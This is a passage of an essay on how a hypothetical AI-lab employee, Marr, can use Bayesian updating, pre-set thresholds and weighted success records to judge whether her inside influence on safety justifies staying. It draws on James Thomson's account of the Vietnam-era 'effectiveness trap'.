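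Suppose an effective insider gets what she asks for in 60% of attempts, while an ineffective one gets it in 20%, which is roughly how often the lab would have made the change anyway. Marr starts out thinking she is equally likely to be either. After ten attempts of similar difficulty, she has three successes.

Each success is three times as likely if she is effective (0.6 ÷ 0.2), so it triples the odds that she is. Each failure is half as likely (0.4 ÷ 0.8), so it halves them. The odds were 1 to 1, and they are now:

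3<sup>3</sup> × (1/2)<sup>7</sup> = 27/128, or about 0.21 to 1

That is a probability of 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 17%. The result depends heavily on her starting estimate and on how she graded each attempt.

| Successes in ten attempts | Chance she is effective, if she began at 50% | If she began at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 12% |
| 3 | 17% | 46% |
| 4 | 56% | 84% |
| 5 | 88% | 97% |

If she counts one near miss as a success, her estimate rises from 17% to 56%. A strict rule for what counts as a success therefore matters more for this estimate than for a Brier score, which one generous verdict would change only slightly.

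The choice between two types of insider is also too simple. Suppose she adds a third, a moderately effective insider who succeeds 40% of the time, and gives each type a one-third chance at the start. After three successes in ten, she has a 9% chance of being highly effective, a 47% chance of being moderately effective, and a 44% chance of being ineffective. She has good reason to doubt that she is highly effective, but she still can't tell whether she makes a modest difference or none. To find out, she would need the evidence about individual decisions described earlier.

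### Deciding beforehand what would be enough

A lower estimate should change Marr's decision only if it makes staying worse than her best alternative. Before she has any results, she can work out roughly how low the estimate would have to be.

Suppose she values a year of work by an effective insider at 10 units and by an ineffective one at 1. She puts the harm from her help to the training teams at 3 units a year in either case, and values the best job she could get outside the lab at 2. If p is the probability that she is effective, a year at the lab is worth:

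10p + 1(1 − p) − 3 = 9p − 2

This is more than 2 only if p is above 4/9, or about 44%. If she began at 50%, four successes in ten would leave her estimate above that threshold, but three would not. If she began at 80%, three successes would leave it at 46%, just above the threshold, so she needs to write down her starting probability as well as the threshold. The units are invented and no two people would choose the same ones, but choosing them in advance forces her to say how effective she would have to be to justify the job.

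She can also check how often a threshold would mislead her. If she decides to reconsider her job after three or fewer successes in ten, an effective insider would still meet that threshold about 5% of the time through bad luck, and an ineffective one would avoid it about 12% of the time through good luck.

Fixing the date matters too. An ineffective insider has only a 3% chance of succeeding in at least half of her first ten attempts. But if she can stop and judge herself at any time from the fourth attempt onwards, there is a 21% chance that her record will look that good at some point. Marr should name both the number of attempts and a latest date, such as "after ten attempts or eighteen months, whichever comes first". She needs the date because she might never reach ten attempts if she stops trying.

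If Marr crosses the threshold, she might not resign at once but first ask for a post closer to the release decisions, stop supplying the training teams, or set a second and final review six months later. She should write down these steps in advance too, because otherwise she could keep inventing new ones. If she discovers something serious, such as a manager hiding test results, she shouldn't wait for the tenth attempt.

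She may find that no result would make her leave. In that case she must have some reason for staying other than her influence, and she should stop telling her friends that influence is why she stays. The record can still help her choose better arguments.

### Successes of unequal importance

A plain success rate counts an extra chart in a weekly report the same as a delayed release. Before each attempt, Marr can weight it by how much the change would reduce the danger if the lab made it. Suppose she makes six small requests with a weight of 1, three medium ones with a weight of 5, and one large one with a weight of 30, for a total of 51. She succeeds with two small requests and a medium one, which is 30% of her attempts but only 7/51, or 14%, by weight. A colleague who makes the same ten requests and succeeds only with the large one has a success rate of 10%, but 59% by weight.

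The colleague has done more good if the lab would not have made the change without her. But her result depends on one event, so it is weak evidence that she could do it again. Marr should judge how persuasive she is by the simple count within each class of request, and how much has changed by the weighted total.

She then has to weigh the total against her work on capabilities. Suppose she has brought earlier testing forward by fifteen months and given a training team a six-week head start. She can compare the two by finding the point at which they cancel out. Fifteen months is about 65 weeks, or about eleven times as long as six weeks. If she thinks a week of faster development does more than eleven times as much harm as a week of earlier testing does good, then by her own estimate her work has done more harm than good so far. This ratio is still hard to judge, but it is more definite than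 whether her influence "outweighs" her other work, and she can ask people who disagree with her what ratio they would choose.

### One rare crisis

A defender of staying could accept all of this and still say that Marr is measuring the wrong thing. She could be right to stay even if all her ordinary attempts fail, because her value may lie in being the one person who can persuade the executives, years from now, not to release a disastrous model. If preventing the disaster has a weight of 1,000 on her scale, even a 2% chance of doing so is worth 20 units, nearly three times the 7 units she has achieved.

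This is a serious objection, and a dull record can't refute it. But anyone who relies on it expects such moments to come from time to time, and can say how often. Suppose Marr thought there was a 20% chance each year of a moment when her presence would be decisive, and a sceptical friend put it at 2%. She gives the two views even odds. Five years pass without such a moment. The chance of that is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, on her view and 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90%, on her friend's. The probability that her view is right falls to:

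0.33 / (0.33 + 0.90) ≈ 27%

Five years is a long time to wait for a result this modest. After the eighteen months she originally allowed herself, the figure would have fallen only to 42%.

She could protect her view by claiming a smaller chance. If she had said 5% a year, five quiet years would leave her at 46%, so she would have learned almost nothing. But she would then expect only a 23% chance of any decisive moment in five years, compared with 67% on her original view. A smaller chance is harder to test, but it is also a weaker reason to stay unless the harm she might prevent is enormous.

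She could also argue that the danger grows as models improve, so the quiet early years prove little. That is reasonable, but she should then write down a chance for each year. If she begins with 1% and doubles it every year, reaching 16% in the fifth year, five quiet years would lower her estimate only from 50% to 44%. The chance for the sixth year is 32%, so another quiet year would lower her estimate to 36%. She can't restart the schedule whenever a year passes quietly.

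The yearly figure also combines several conditions. The crisis has to come, she has to know about it in time, she has to speak, and the executives have to listen. If she gives the crisis a 20% chance each year and the other three conditions, each given the ones before it, 50%, 80% and 40%, the chance that she prevents it is about 3% a year.

She can test the last three conditions without waiting for a catastrophe, because labs have smaller crises, such as a security scare or a fault found just before a release. She might expect executives to consult her in 60% of these if they would listen to her in a large one, and in 20% if they would not. If she starts with a 50% probability that they would listen, and they consult her in one small crisis out of five, that probability falls to 16%. Small crises are an imperfect test, because executives may ignore a specialist over a minor fault but turn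 to her at once when they are frightened. Still, if they never tell her about a problem until it is over, they seem unlikely to consult her during the worst one.

### The effectiveness trap

Saving one's influence for a crisis has another weakness, which officials in Washington showed during the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an article for The Atlantic, James Thomson (1968) drew on his five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House to describe an "effectiveness trap" that kept doubters from speaking out or resigning. An official's most valuable asset was his reputation for being effective, and he could lose it by objecting too often, so he gave way on one issue to keep his influence for the next. Thomson wrote that even senior men whose place in history was secure stayed silent for fear of losing their connection with power.

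Each decision to stay silent may be sensible, but the same reasoning can justify silence indefinitely, because there is always a later issue and the official always has more influence to lose. An official who is wisely saving her credibility can behave for years exactly like one who will never use it.

They should behave differently when the crisis comes, so Marr can list now the events that would make her risk her position. Her list might include a release after a failed cyberattack test, an order to leave a result out of a safety report, and a decision to end the tests. If one of these happens and she stays silent, she can no longer say that she is saving her influence for it. When she records a withheld objection in her Friday notes, she can also name which of these events she is saving her credibility for.

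Being consulted doesn't prove that Marr has escaped it. When the undersecretary of state George Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked for his views from time to time, everyone felt that the other side had been given a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters" and admitted that he had enjoyed being called his own superior's "favorite dove". Marr should therefore look, in small crises too, for cases where the executives gave something up after hearing her.

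Thomson also noticed that the White House used its doubters to calm the public, because they were good at talking to other doubters. One colleague spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. If the lab asks Marr to reassure worried journalists or applicants, she should log the hours and what she told them. This work may strengthen the lab as much as her software does, and it would not appear in a log of technical help.

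Thomson's account is one man's recollection of a policy that failed, so it does not prove that staying silent is always a mistake. He had no way to count the officials who held back and later prevented something. He also conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. That concession supports speaking from inside, as Ball did, more than staying inside and saying nothing.

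### Side effects of keeping score

Marr may start to choose attempts that she can win. If she makes ten trivial requests and gets eight of them, the calculation with 60% and 20% would make her more than 99% sure that she is effective, although almost anyone might have got the same eight. She therefore needs separate success rates for small and large requests. A fall in the average weight of her attempts, or a rise in the number of important objections she withholds, would suggest that she is avoiding difficult attempts. She should also allow herself some attempts that she expects to lose, because a warning with a 5% chance of success may be the most valuable thing she does all year, even if it lowers her success rate.

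She may also move the threshold when she gets close to it. In late 1964, by Thomson's account, some planners believed that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table. When someone asked what would happen if the strikes failed, the answer was four more weeks of bombing. In 1965 and 1966, Thomson and other doubters kept their own hopes up by telling themselves there would be a peace conference within six months.

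Marr can still have good reasons to change a threshold. If the lab moves her to a new team after her sixth attempt, the first six may no longer be a fair test. Before she changes the threshold, she can ask whether she would have made the same change if all six had succeeded. She can then add the new threshold as a dated amendment and report the result under both thresholds at the review.

Keeping the record could also make Marr feel entitled to do the harm she writes down. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good, though they disagree about how strong it is. Marr might give a training team more help than she otherwise would because she knows she will log it honestly, even though an accurate entry doesn't reduce the harm. She can reduce the temptation by reviewing her capabilities work before her successes each time,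 and by setting a limit on capabilities work in advance. For example, she could decide to ask for a different role if the training teams credit her with saving them more than three months in a year.

The time this takes is easier to estimate. Suppose she spends three hours on the starting statement, twenty minutes on each of twelve entries, two minutes on each Friday note and ninety minutes on each quarterly review. Over eighteen months, that comes to about 19 hours, or 0.6% of a forty-hour working week. Tracing the causes of a decision takes much longer, but she can save that for the few attempts that could move her across the 44% line.
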